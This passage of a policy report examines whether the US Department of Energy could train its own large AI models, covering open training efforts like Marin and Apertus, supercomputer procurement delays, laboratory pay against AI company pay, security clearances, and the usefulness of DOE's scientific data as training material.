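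Marin had more staff, so it could do trial runs. Before the big run, the team trained four smaller versions of the model, using only about 1 per cent of the final run's computation, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026), a Chinese press report. Dial describes several faults found during the preparations. In one, a number in the model's final layer collapsed about once in 10,000 steps, and only in one run out of ten. Without the smaller runs, a team might have spent weeks finding it.

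Marin also published a forecast of the model's final score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts many kinds of text. It based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. It is still unclear whether the forecast held, though Hall wrote about two weeks into the run that it was "lining up with our predictions", and two earlier models had finished within 1 per cent of their own targets. Even a good score would be weak evidence that the forecasting method works, because the team planned to improve the model during the run and treated the forecast as a minimum.

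For now, a smaller Marin model, Snowball, is a better guide to quality because it has been through post-training. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The companies' closed models are even further ahead. Before post-training, Snowball nevertheless beat Marin's older 32-billion-parameter model on the tests Marin had chosen for that model, using a tenth as much computation. About a year of better methods had therefore improved results at least as much as a tenfold increase in computation would have.

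### What DOE could copy

DOE could provide the machine time for runs of this size today. A quarter of Frontier's nodes could train a model like Apertus in two months, using about 4 per cent of the machine's annual capacity. DOE would have to reserve those nodes for one project, as CSCS did.

Much of the preparation is public too. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin assembled its training text from 152 open datasets, removed duplicates and ran about 1,000 small experiments to choose the mixture. The code and experimental results are free to use. Post-training is harder to copy because, Feuer says, the open software for reinforcement learning is immature and little good training data for it is public. His team made more than 100 versions of Snowball while working out what helped.

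The choice of chips also matters. Alps and Marin's latest machine both use NVIDIA chips, and NVIDIA engineers helped the Swiss fix theirs. Marin had previously trained on Google's chips and moved its software to NVIDIA's in time for the August start, so changing makers need not take years. But Argonne and Oak Ridge have had to move software away from NVIDIA's chips, and will have an easier time once Solstice arrives.

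Shanghai's method depends on starting from a strong open model. Alibaba's was the obvious choice for a Chinese laboratory, but DOE may not want to build on a Chinese model, particularly for security work. DOE's partner Arcee has its own base models, called Trinity, but if they are weaker than Alibaba's, the scientific training would have more to make up for.

How much the remaining gap matters depends on what the model is for. Dial distinguishes models meant to approach the frontier from models meant to be people's first choice. The first kind loses value gradually as its quality falls, while the second is worth little unless it matches the best available. Marin is the first kind, since researchers can learn from how it was made even if they use another model for their daily work. A general assistant for DOE's scientists would be the second kind, and most of them would probably ignore one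 that was nine to fifteen months behind. A model that predicts the properties of materials better than any other could be their first choice for that job, even if it writes code badly.

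## Can the government buy AI computers fast enough?

DOE usually takes about five years to buy a supercomputer, from the request for bids to general use. A faster method the department introduced in 2025 produced the Lux machine at Oak Ridge in just under 13 months. But Lux is small by AI standards, and Solstice, which would be far more useful for training, was still in planning in mid-2026.

These delays matter because sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a machine takes four years to arrive, annual sales will have grown nearly 40-fold in the meantime, and the machine will be smaller by that factor relative to what everyone else is buying.

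### How a normal purchase works

A purchase starts when a laboratory argues that its present computer can't do the research DOE will want several years later. If DOE accepts this "mission need", the project must pass a series of formal approvals. DOE first chooses among the alternatives and sets a cost range, then fixes the budget, schedule and required performance, then lets the laboratory spend money on the machine, and finally declares the project complete. Reviewers from outside the project examine it along the way.

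DOE also pays vendors to develop technology it expects to need. In 2017 it awarded six companies, including AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, $258 million over three years for work towards exascale computers. The companies had to contribute at least 40 per cent of the total cost.

In April 2018, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore issued the request for proposals that led to Frontier and El Capitan. Bidders had to predict how fast a set of scientific programs would run on chips that nobody had yet made. Lockwood writes that vendors facing such a request need many different experts to answer dozens of pages of technical requirements, and must quote a price for hardware "beyond any credible hardware roadmap".

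Cray won the Frontier contract, worth more than $600 million, in May 2019, with AMD supplying the chips. Oak Ridge expected the machine in 2021. The cabinets arrived that autumn, and Frontier entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2022, but it was not yet ready for most scientists. A laboratory first runs acceptance tests to check that all the parts work, that agreed programs run at the promised speed, and that the machine keeps running for weeks under a realistic mix of jobs. Selected research teams, who have often spent years adapting their software, then get early access. Oak Ridge opened Frontier fully in April 2023, five years after the request.

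Aurora shows how badly procurement can go when the promised chips fail to appear. In April 2015 Argonne ordered a machine from Intel for 2018, with less than a fifth of the 64-bit speed Aurora eventually reached. Intel then cancelled the processor that machine was designed around. DOE and Intel agreed on a new exascale design for 2021, based on a graphics chip that Intel had never built, and that chip was late too. Intel installed the last of the hardware in June 2023, and Aurora passed one exaflop in May 2024. Argonne opened it to all researchers in January 2025, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *2025 Annual Report* counts 2025 as Aurora's first year. By then Intel was winding down the chip line, so Aurora's chips had no direct successor.

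### How quickly companies build

In 2024, Lockwood compared DOE with two companies. Oak Ridge took four years to go from Summit, a machine of a few hundred petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), to Frontier, an exascale machine. Lockwood says Microsoft made the same jump in less than two years. Elon Musk's xAI, working with NVIDIA, went from the first rack to the first job on an exascale cluster in under three weeks.

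The xAI figure covers only the last stage of a project, so it isn't comparable to Frontier's four years from request to ranking. Frontier's closest equivalent is the roughly eight months between the arrival of its cabinets and its ranking. xAI said the whole site took 122 days, which is still very fast. The company was buying H100s, which were already in mass production, and putting them in an existing factory building. It also ran gas turbines there for months before the county granted an air permit, which a national laboratory could hardly do.

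Most of Frontier's five years passed before any hardware reached Oak Ridge, because DOE had ordered a design that did not yet exist. Faster installation would have saved little time. Lockwood suggests two ways DOE could have halved the wait. It could have insisted on delivery in 2020 and accepted a smaller machine, which would have given scientists two more years of work. Or it could have started in 2020 and chosen from products that vendors were about to release anyway, with fewer risks and contract changes.

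DOE would have lost something either way. A machine bought in 2020 would probably have fallen well short of an exaflop, and the early contracts helped AMD develop the chips that a 2020 buyer would have chosen from. But buying existing chips looks better for AI, because the chips a laboratory needs are already on sale to other customers. Lockwood also doubts that DOE's early orders did much for AI chips. Summit, in 2018, was the first large DOE machine to contain NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the circuits that later made AI training fast, but its launch announcement did not mention them.

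He contrasts DOE with a hypothetical twenty-person AI start-up. The start-up asks for a certain number of exaflops and petabytes by a certain date, expects them within weeks, and goes to another supplier if they don't arrive. It also wants the option to switch to the next chip after a year. A supplier with limited staff and plenty of demand will usually prefer the start-up.

### What DOE gets for waiting

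**A lower price** is one benefit of buying slowly. Lockwood concedes that buying quickly costs more for the same performance. Frontier's contract comes to about $42 million per exaflop at 16 bits. The first chips at Colossus 2, three years later, cost about $33 million per exaflop by Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures are hard to compare exactly, because the Colossus 2 figure includes the buildings and power supply, and chips usually improve a good deal in three years, but they aren't evidence that DOE overpaid.

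Competition also protects DOE if a vendor fails. In the purchase that first produced Aurora, Oak Ridge and Argonne had to choose different designs. When Intel failed to deliver, Oak Ridge was unaffected because it had bought from IBM and NVIDIA. The contract also put some of the risk on Intel. In late 2021 the company took a $300 million charge on its federal business, which the trade press linked to Aurora. An AI company that buys whatever NVIDIA sells avoids Argonne's problem, but it isn't protected in this way if NVIDIA fails to deliver.

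Acceptance tests only partly ensure **reliability**. They let a laboratory withhold payment until a machine works, but they reflect normal scientific use, not a training run that lasts for weeks. Bad nodes were still crashing training jobs on Argonne's Aurora more than a year after it opened. DOE could fix this cheaply by adding a long training run to the tests.

**Fit with scientific software** is the benefit that matters least for training. DOE has decades of simulation programs that need 64-bit arithmetic, or whose users believe they do, and it buys machines that run them well. Lockwood thinks the department should separate what science requires from what scientists find convenient, and start by asking what it would take to get a useful answer with 16-bit numbers. That is a fair challenge for a simulation machine, but a machine bought to train language models doesn't need to run the old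 programs, so much of the usual buying process is unnecessary.

### The faster deals

The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) introduced a new model in October 2025, in which companies would invest alongside the department and share the computing power. DOE said this would cut the time needed to set up a machine "from years to months". Lux was the first example. DOE announced it together with Discovery, Frontier's successor, which it was buying the traditional way, and put the combined public and private investment at more than $1 billion. A day later it announced Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, with NVIDIA and Oracle.

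| Machine | Type of purchase | Announced | Date first promised | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (Argonne) | traditional | April 2015 | 2018 | open to all since January 2025 |
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | traditional | May 2019 | 2021 | fully open since April 2023 |
| Doudna (Berkeley) | traditional | May 2025 | 2026 | due by the end of the year |
| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | traditional | October 2025 | 2028 | on order |
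| Lux (Oak Ridge) | partnership | October 2025 | early 2026 | opened November 2026 |
| Equinox (Argonne) | partnership | October 2025 | first half of 2026 | missed that date |
| Solstice (Argonne) | partnership | October 2025 | none | in planning at last report |

Lux was late by its own schedule. In mid-2026 AMD described it as still under construction and expected the first funded projects to start in October. It entered the TOP500 on 16 November, in 14th place, and was live by the 20th, according to Amir. It still arrived faster than Frontier, which took about three years to get from its contract announcement to the same list. Lux was easier to build, because AMD had already released its chips and Oak Ridge had a building ready. It has just over 4,000 chips, which makes it about 70 per cent as fast as Frontier for AI.

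Equinox was supposed to be the quick part of the Argonne deal. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), the US Department of Energy (DOE) said construction would begin immediately and promised delivery in 2026. But at the end of June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". Equinox therefore missed NVIDIA's target of the first half of the year, and by early December less than four weeks remained before DOE's own deadline.

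Machines bought through the traditional process are not obviously doing worse. The Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil* reported in autumn 2026 that DOE still aimed to deliver Doudna, which Dell is building for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, before the end of the year. NVIDIA expects Mission and Vision, two machines at Los Alamos, to be running in 2027. Discovery will take longer. DOE asked for bids in the summer of 2024, and Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity* gives 2028 for delivery and 2029 for the first users. That is about five years, as it was for Frontier, so the traditional process has not become faster.

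### Who pays for the new machines, and who may use them?

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has published fairly detailed terms for Lux. AMD invests alongside DOE, and the laboratory operates the machine for DOE, as it does Frontier. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, half for the Genesis Mission and half for paying users. AMD will use some of the paid half to develop and test its own products and offer the rest to public or private partners. Each customer has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, so the paid half has room for at most five customers at a time, and fewer once AMD has taken its share.

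Arena Physica may be one of them. It plans to train a model of electromagnetic fields on Lux with AMD's help, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). Companies could already pay to do private work on DOE's computers, but reserving half a machine for them is new.

The published terms leave out who owns the hardware and how much AMD contributed. Lockwood understands that AMD will buy computing time from Oak Ridge at a price that recovers the laboratory's costs. If so, AMD's investment is at least partly a promise to be a large customer, and DOE may have had to provide much of the money upfront. When DOE announced the machines, Jon Peddie Research described a different arrangement in which Oak Ridge would host and run them while the companies designed, built and helped finance them. Oracle's role has also changed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's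 original announcement, *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025), described Oracle's cloud as part of Lux, but Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026.

Sharing a machine makes it much less useful for a long training run. At the 35 per cent utilisation assumed for Frontier, all of Lux would take about 11 months to perform 10^26 operations. The Genesis half would take 22 months, and no other Genesis project could use it during that time. Lux is better suited to continued pre-training and small scientific models.

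Much less is public about the Argonne machines. The US Department of Energy (DOE) said only that government and industry would share the investment and the computing power. Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would go, or what research it was for. Argonne has since said that both machines will be on its campus, with Equinox in the existing computing building, but the funding is still the main unknown. At the cost per chip that Epoch AI estimates for the first chips at Colossus 2, 100,000 Blackwell chips with buildings and power would cost about $8 billion. DOE's $320 million for the whole Genesis platform would cover about 4 per cent of that.

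If DOE paid 4 per cent of Solstice's cost and received a proportional share of its computing time, it would get the equivalent of about 4,000 chips, or roughly another Lux. It will probably get a better deal, because it can also offer land, electricity, skilled operators and the prestige of having it as a customer. Kyle Lamb of VAST Data, Lockwood's current employer, told Fierce Network that vendors use DOE as a proving ground because its staff push large systems hard and find faults before commercial customers do. Lockwood argued in 2024 that AI companies had little reason to work with DOE because they want to use computers, not sell them. The new deals don't really contradict him, since AMD and NVIDIA are sellers.

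But the share of Solstice that DOE negotiates matters as much as the delivery date. A project that would take five months on the whole machine would take ten on half of it.

### Yearly budgets

Congress normally funds DOE one year at a time. Officials prepare each request well over a year before the money arrives, so in 2026 they were planning for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027. Chip makers now release a new generation roughly every year. Congress usually fails to pass a budget before the fiscal year starts, and until it does, agencies continue on the previous year's budget and generally can't begin new projects. A laboratory can spread the payments for a computer over several years, but the vendor then has to accept the risk that a later Congress won't provide the rest.

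The federal budget process suits a machine like Frontier, which DOE planned years ahead and will use for at least five years. It is a poor way to buy AI chips, because the best specification and the price may change between the budget request and the appropriation. A private partner can commit its own money at once. DOE announced the Lux and Solstice partnerships in the fourth week of a government shutdown, when it could hardly have started a conventional project of that size.

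Renting avoids some of the delay, so a first attempt could start sooner. The US Department of Energy (DOE) said that, as part of the Argonne deal, Oracle would immediately give DOE researchers access to NVIDIA chips it already had. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32 million hours on a Blackwell chip at 35 per cent utilisation. At an assumed $3 to $5 an hour, that is roughly $95 million to $160 million, which DOE could afford without a new law. The experiments and failed attempts around the run could multiply the bill by ten, and a laboratory would have to find about 44,000 connected chips free for a month. Renting would also be an expensive way to keep training models for years, and it wouldn't suit data that has to stay on the laboratories' own machines.

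### Competition and public control

If DOE makes deals faster by negotiating with one chip maker at a time, taxpayers can't tell whether another would have offered more computing or asked for a smaller share of it. The chosen company also gains an advantage in the next purchase, because the laboratory's staff will have adapted their software to its chips. AMD supplied Frontier, then Lux, and will supply Discovery.

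Public control is also weaker. DOE and panels of scientists allocate nearly all of the computing time on Frontier, while AMD has a large say over half of the time on Lux. Congress loses some influence too, because DOE can trade computing time, land and power for private investment without requesting an appropriation that members could debate.

The US Department of Energy defends the partnerships by saying that they bring more computing, sooner, at a shared cost. It also says that they continue its long history of working with industry, and stresses that Discovery went through a competitive procurement. This is a reasonable defence of Lux, which is fairly small and gave scientists a new machine at least two years before Discovery will. It is less convincing for Solstice, which involves perhaps ten times what Frontier cost, on terms that are not public.

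DOE can buy quickly without giving up competition. Lockwood's start-up compares suppliers quickly because it asks for something they already sell. DOE could publish a one-page request for a given amount of AI computing by a given date, give AMD, NVIDIA and the cloud companies a month to bid, and publish the winner's terms.

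## Can the laboratories hire and keep the people?

Buying chips faster would not help DOE much without people who know how to train models on them. DOE could probably find enough people for one large model, since ten full-time staff trained the biggest Marin model and the laboratories already employ tens of thousands of scientists and engineers. Keeping a team that matches the companies' teams year after year would be much harder, because the companies pay several times as much and can hire foreign researchers whom a weapons laboratory has to turn away.

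### How DOE controls pay

Most laboratory staff work for contractors, so they aren't on the civil service pay scale. The contractors pay them and DOE reimburses the cost. Under DOE's acquisition rule *970.3102-506 Compensation for personal services*, contractors normally decide what each person earns, within job grades, pay policies and pay-rise budgets that DOE has approved. An individual's pay needs approval from DOE's contracting officer only if it exceeds a set threshold and DOE reimburses at least half of it.

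Congress also caps how much of any contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. Salary, bonuses and deferred pay count towards the cap, which rises each year in line with American pay generally. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) lists a cap of $671,000 for 2025. Shire and Buchanan (2026), in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, used the official formula to calculate a cap of $695,000 for 2026. Because the cap limits only reimbursement, the University of Chicago could pay an Argonne engineer more if it covered the difference. The energy secretary can also make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers.

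A laboratory's contract may set a lower limit. Under Fermilab's *Prime Contract*, the agreement for running DOE's particle physics laboratory in Illinois, DOE will reimburse no more than the director's base salary for any other employee's combined salary and bonuses. The contracting officer can approve exceptions case by case.

Pay must also be "reasonable", which DOE judges mainly by what other employers pay. Gonzalez (2024) described this as a comparison with companies of the same size, industry and location in *Approval Procedures for Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*, a memo to the officials who review pay. For Argonne, near Chicago, that could leave out the San Francisco companies that its AI engineers are most likely to join. But Gonzalez also wrote that pay should be comparable to pay in the labour market where a contractor competes for staff, and that contractors may aim above the market median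 for jobs they classify as critical skills. So a laboratory could argue for comparing its engineers' pay with Anthropic's. It would need salary surveys to make the case, because federal rules don't treat resignations or refused offers as evidence that higher pay is reasonable.

### What the laboratories and the companies pay

Job advertisements are the best public guide to laboratory pay. In April 2026, Argonne National Laboratory advertised for a *Staff Scientist* specializing in post-training and reinforcement learning for scientific models. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Research Scientist* (2026) and Berkeley Lab's *Machine Learning Engineer* give higher pay ranges for jobs in California, where living costs more. The highest laboratory range in the table is for leading AI operations at Lawrence Livermore. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* describes a close equivalent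 at a company.

| Employer | Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne National Laboratory | post-training and reinforcement learning scientist, 2026 | $94,486–$147,399 |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | computer vision and machine-learning scientist, 2026 | $146,340–$222,564 |
| Berkeley Lab | machine-learning engineer, 2025 | $136,440–$262,224 |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | AI operations lead, 2026 | $227,430–$288,396 |
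| Anthropic | pre-training research engineer, 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 |

The midpoint of Anthropic's pay range is about five times Argonne's. Gonzalez told officials to expect pay rises of about 3.8 per cent for 2025. At that rate, and without a promotion, someone at the top of Argonne's range would take 23 years to reach the bottom of Anthropic's.

Shares widen the gap, because a laboratory has none to offer. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth $1.5 million each on average in 2025. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. That average is above the top of the advertised salary range, so it must include much more than salary, presumably mostly shares. A few very large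 awards can pull up such averages, and shares can lose their value.

The federal cap doesn't explain why the laboratories pay so much less, since it is more than twice the highest laboratory salary in the table. DOE could pay 20 specialists the full $695,000 each for about $14 million a year, less than 0.2% of the roughly $8 billion that Solstice might cost with its buildings and power. But at Anthropic's average cost per employee, Stevens's proposed staff of 2,000 would cost $2.4 billion a year, which is everything the 2024 Senate bill would have provided.

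For a small team, resentment among existing staff is more likely to be a problem than cost. Argonne lists "internal equity" among the factors that determine an offer, and a physicist with 20 years' experience might well object to a new engineer earning four times as much.

### How many people does a large run need?

Teams on published projects range from one person to several hundred. Marin had one full-time engineer and later ten, while Apertus had a core team of about 20 and some 70 other contributors. The *Intern-S1* report lists more than 170 people, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500.

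Author lists are a poor measure of effort, because someone who helped for a week may appear beside someone who worked for two years. Meta's list also covers a whole family of models and experiments with images and speech. The ten people listed for Marin relied heavily on data and software that others had published. A reasonable guess is that a model like Apertus takes about 20 full-time specialists and several dozen part-time contributors. A general model that competes with the companies' best models would take many more, especially for post-training.

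The AuroraGPT working groups at Argonne National Laboratory indicate which roles are needed. They cover planning, data, model design and performance, pre-training, post-training, evaluation and safety, inference (running the finished model), and distribution and communication. The laboratories already have people for several of these, including engineers who keep very large computers running and scientists who can prepare specialised data and judge whether an answer about plasma physics makes sense.

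People who have already trained a large language model are much scarcer. One of them might have spotted AuroraGPT's rounding error sooner. Argonne seems to expect to teach some of these skills on the job, since its advertisement for a reinforcement learning scientist lists reinforcement learning experience as preferred, not required.

A long run also needs somebody on call at all hours. Five people working 40 hours a week can barely cover that, so a team of ten has little slack unless its software can recover from most faults by itself, as Marin's did.

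### Clearances and foreign researchers

Livermore's machine-learning post requires a Q clearance, DOE's highest level, which is open only to US citizens and involves a federal background investigation. Many AI researchers working in the United States grew up abroad, so a citizenship rule excludes a large part of the field. Anthropic, by contrast, sponsors visas and retains an immigration lawyer to help with them. Applicants from outside Livermore also have to pass a drug test that includes marijuana, although California allows recreational use. Some staff can't take phones, smart watches or wireless headphones into their work areas.

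Unclassified work is more open to non-citizens. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Numerical Data Compression Postdoctoral Researcher* (2026) did not require citizenship, though anyone staying longer than 179 days needs a background investigation. According to Argonne's advertisement, which doesn't mention citizenship, DOE restricts employees' involvement in activities sponsored by foreign governments, and staff may need a government access authorisation.

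DOE could avoid part of the problem by dividing the work. An open team could pre-train a model on unclassified data, and a smaller cleared team could then train it further on classified data. The cleared team would still need some people who understand training, but fewer than 20.

### Temporary jobs and uncertain budgets

Some laboratory jobs are permanent, including the machine-learning posts at Livermore and Berkeley in the table, but many others are temporary. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advertised a computing job with a six-year limit, and the postdoctoral post in its *Machine Learning* pays $138,480 and lasts at most three years. Berkeley Lab's *Postdoctoral Researcher* is a two-year appointment, and renewal depends partly on continuing funds. Short posts are normal for young scientists but suit model training badly, because someone who joins for two years may leave just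 as the team starts to plan its second model.

Project money can be equally short-lived, and AuroraGPT began on a laboratory's internal research fund. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that DOE had awarded Argonne $30 million for a consortium to build self-improving scientific models. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, that would pay for about 25 people for one year. At the House hearing where Gil discussed the awards, Deborah Ross, a Democrat, complained that the administration had proposed a 7 per cent cut to DOE's Office of Science and had "fired world-class scientists". Even if the cut never happens, the proposal can make a permanent job look less secure to someone choosing between offers.

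There seem to be no public figures on how many AI specialists the laboratories hire each year, how many refuse offers, or how many leave for companies, so the evidence is anecdotal. Lockwood wrote that he left his DOE laboratory partly because its ambitions in computing were drifting away from where the technology industry was going, and he didn't mention pay. This is only one case, and he worked on computing infrastructure, not on training models, but it suggests that higher salaries alone wouldn't keep everyone. DOE could learn more by asking each laboratory how many AI staff resigned last year and where they went.

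### Papers or working products

Lockwood also wrote that DOE and the companies reward different work. Many of DOE's researchers advance by publishing papers and winning grants, so they spend their time writing, serving on review panels and making slides for sponsors. Companies reward people for contributing to products that customers use, and have far more engineers per manager. He wrote that neither system was necessarily more valuable, but expected friction when people from the two work together.

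The difference also matters within a laboratory, because so much of the work of training a model would not make a good paper. Somebody has to remove duplicate PDFs, restart failed jobs and check that a software update hasn't changed the results. A scientist whose promotion depends on publications would do better to invent a new optimiser and test it on a small model. The job advertisements partly reflect this difference. Argonne expects its new scientist to conduct original research and report it in publications, conference talks and software. Anthropic looks for people who willingly take on tasks outside their job description, and it describes its staff as one team working on a few large efforts.

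But Lockwood's description doesn't fit everyone at the laboratories. Berkeley's machine-learning engineer would mainly build AI services and help scientists use them, and the duties don't include publishing. Most of the people who trained Apertus came from universities, where papers count for at least as much as they do at the laboratories. A laboratory director could change the incentives without asking Congress, by promoting people for building a model that scientists use.

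### What the laboratories can offer instead

Some people will accept much less money to work on fusion, disease or nuclear security. Access to X-ray sources, particle accelerators and exascale computers that few companies have may also attract them, as may the chance to publish, since AI companies keep most of their best methods secret. Permanent staff also get unusually good benefits. Berkeley Lab's *HPC/AI Programming Environment Engineer* lists a pension or similar retirement plan and an annual winter shutdown. A laboratory can offer all of this without matching Anthropic's pay, but it would have to find the people who care about it.

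**Joint university posts** can raise someone's income and status. Stevens and Foster, two of AuroraGPT's leaders, are both University of Chicago professors as well as Argonne scientists. Fermilab's contract allows such appointments, and DOE reimburses only its share. A university could therefore set its own rate for its part, and if DOE's share stayed below half, the acquisition rule would not require the contracting officer to approve the person's pay. But few universities could afford to come close to company pay.

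**Staff exchanges** would bring in experience faster than training beginners would. Lockwood suggested AI exchanges modelled on DOE's supercomputing links with Europe and Asia. The Swiss engineers who made Alps reliable enough to train Apertus would be obvious candidates, because Frontier and Aurora use the same kind of network. An exchange with an AI company would be even more valuable, but the company would have to spare people it badly needs and trust them not to reveal its methods.

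**The Genesis fellowships** are DOE's main attempt to increase the supply. DOE plans to support about 100 doctoral students in programmes that combine AI with a scientific field, according to its *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). It may spend up to $100 million, of which $20 million is for fiscal year 2027 and the rest depends on Congress. Each fellow will do one research placement at a DOE laboratory or facility and another at a company.

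The degrees take four years, so students who start in autumn 2027 would finish in 2031, too late for any model DOE is planning now. The announcement includes no obligation to work for a laboratory afterwards, and the company placement might well lead to a job offer. Even so, if a quarter of the fellows chose the laboratories, DOE would gain a group of specialists larger than the core team of Apertus.

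### One model or a lasting group

For a single model, DOE could borrow most of the team. It could release staff from several laboratories for a year or two and ask the chip maker for engineers, as the Swiss did with NVIDIA. It could also hire a few veterans on short contracts, since a pay cut is easier to accept for one interesting project than for a whole career.

Success would make a lasting group harder to keep together, because Anthropic wants to hire people who have just helped lead a frontier-scale run. Its offers would arrive as the laboratory was starting its next model. If a fifth of the team left each year, only about half of the original members would remain after three years, and some of their replacements would still be learning.

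DOE would need many more people to invent better methods as fast as the companies do. As a rough estimate from Tadepalli's formula for progress in methods, DOE would improve its methods at about an eighth of Anthropic's rate if it had a tenth of Anthropic's researchers and a sixth of its computing. No plausible exponents in the formula would make the two rates equal.

DOE would need far fewer people if it only copied published methods. A laboratory group of 20 to 50 people could probably stay roughly a year behind the best open-weight models, about as close as Marin's smaller model, if DOE funded the group for five years at a time and quickly replaced the people who left.

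## How much is the Energy Department's scientific data worth?

A laboratory group a year behind the companies would need some other advantage, and laboratory leaders usually cite their data. In June 2025 Thomas Mason, the director of Los Alamos, listed data among what his laboratory could offer AI companies, according to Nextgov's *Public-private partnerships need more 'efficiency,' Energy official says*. Some of the laboratories' data could give DOE a lead in models for particular sciences, once somebody has cleaned and labelled it. It would add much less to a general language model, because most of it isn't text and the reports and papers DOE has collected would probably make up less than 1 per cent of a modern training set.

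### Five kinds of data

| Kind | Documented size | Who else has it | Can a language model learn from it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and papers | over 1 million paper records; 445,000 full texts online | anyone, for the online texts | yes |
| Code and run logs | 70 codebases in one project; no count of logs | anyone, for open-source code | yes |
| Simulation output | over 10 terabytes for one climate model | often public, or possible to recreate | hardly |
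| Instrument data | petabytes (millions of gigabytes) | often partners in joint experiments | hardly |
| Weapons laboratories' restricted data | 150 million tokens in Sandia's first set | almost nobody | yes, for the text |

**Reports and papers** go to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). According to its *Scientific and Technical Information (STI) Management Training*, OSTI is digitising more than a million physical records dating from the Manhattan Project to 2000, including reports by Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller. About 50,000 new items arrive each year. The office's public website has 445,000 full texts, according to Queen's University Library's *OSTI.GOV*.

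Nobody seems to have published a token count for this collection, but it can be roughly estimated. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes a training set of recent papers from arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers, with 2 billion tokens in 124,459 examples, or about 16,000 tokens each. At the same length, OSTI's online texts and physical records would total about 23 billion tokens, or 70 billion if reports are three times as long as papers. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Stevens wanted the laboratories to prepare 1,000 trillion, so nearly all of them would have had to come from sources other than reports.

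Companies can already read the public reports, because OSTI helps search engines index them. Oak Ridge also used scientific text from outside DOE for its FORGE models. The 257 billion tokens in DOE Data Explorer's *Tokenized Data for FORGE Foundation Models* come from many sources, including CORE, an international collection of open-access papers.

**Code and run logs** are good training data for language models. The National Academies put DOE's open-source code at $407 million a year and counted 70 codebases in the exascale computing project alone. But companies can download open-source code too. The settings and logs that record how scientists ran the programs are much rarer, and a model could learn from them how to set up a reactor simulation, not just describe one. Some of these files are on the hard drives of scientists close to retirement, and the laboratories would need a lot of time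 and money to recreate them.

**Simulation output** consists mostly of numbers, such as the temperature at each point in a model atmosphere. *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (Brewer, Widener and colleagues, 2025) cites ClimaX, a climate model trained on more than ten terabytes of data, and OMat24, a set of over 100 million computed atomic structures. Meta produced OMat24 and made it public. Anyone with the right software and enough computing power can produce more data like it, so DOE has an advantage mainly in simulations that need an exascale machine or restricted software.

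**Instrument data** is by far the largest kind. The X-ray laser at SLAC, a DOE laboratory in California, will produce up to 40 terabytes a second, according to AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026). At that rate, it would take less than two seconds to match the 63 terabytes of Apertus's training data. No laboratory could store a year of this, so SLAC must reduce the data as it arrives. The Rubin Observatory, which DOE funds jointly with the National Science Foundation, will collect 30 petabytes over ten years. Fermilab stores petabytes more, but some of that comes from the CMS experiment at CERN in Switzerland, and physicists in dozens of countries can access the same measurements.

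**The weapons laboratories' restricted data** is the rarest kind and the hardest to measure. Carlson puts Sandia's part of an initial training set at about 150 million tokens, as much text as about 9,000 arXiv papers. The set also draws on Los Alamos and Livermore. The three laboratories must have far more data, including X-ray images and test measurements, but no total is public.

### Why petabytes of measurements are not petabytes of tokens

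*A Comprehensive Analysis of US Science Datasets* (Thompson, 2026) estimates that the Genesis datasets total several exabytes, a "quintillion-token scale" that would be 14,000 times GPT-5's training data. An exabyte is a quintillion bytes, so the estimate seems to assume one token for every few bytes. That ratio is about right for English prose but is of little use for detector readings.

Scientific measurements are far more repetitive than prose. An X-ray laser may take millions of nearly identical pictures of one sample, and many of the pixels record only background noise. If a model were trained to predict every pixel, most of its training would go toward predicting noise. The physicists might publish their findings in a 16,000-token paper, and a language model would learn more from the paper than from the pictures.

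The numbers also mean little without their context. A raw reading from a particle detector might be a channel number, a time and a voltage. To interpret it, a physicist needs to know which part of the detector the channel belongs to and how the team calibrated that part that day. Text usually contains much more of the context needed to interpret it.

Even if every token were useful, nobody could train on a quintillion of them. Training a model with only 1 billion parameters on that many tokens would take 6 × 10^27 operations, 60 times the frontier yardstick, and would occupy the whole of Solstice for about two and a half years. A 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 170 years on the same machine.

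Scientists can train other kinds of model directly on measurements by cutting an image or sensor recording into small patches and treating each patch as a token. A fusion model trained this way may predict plasma behaviour very well. But it won't help a chatbot answer questions about fusion unless someone pairs the recordings with descriptions, and few archives contain such pairs.

### What makes data ready for AI?

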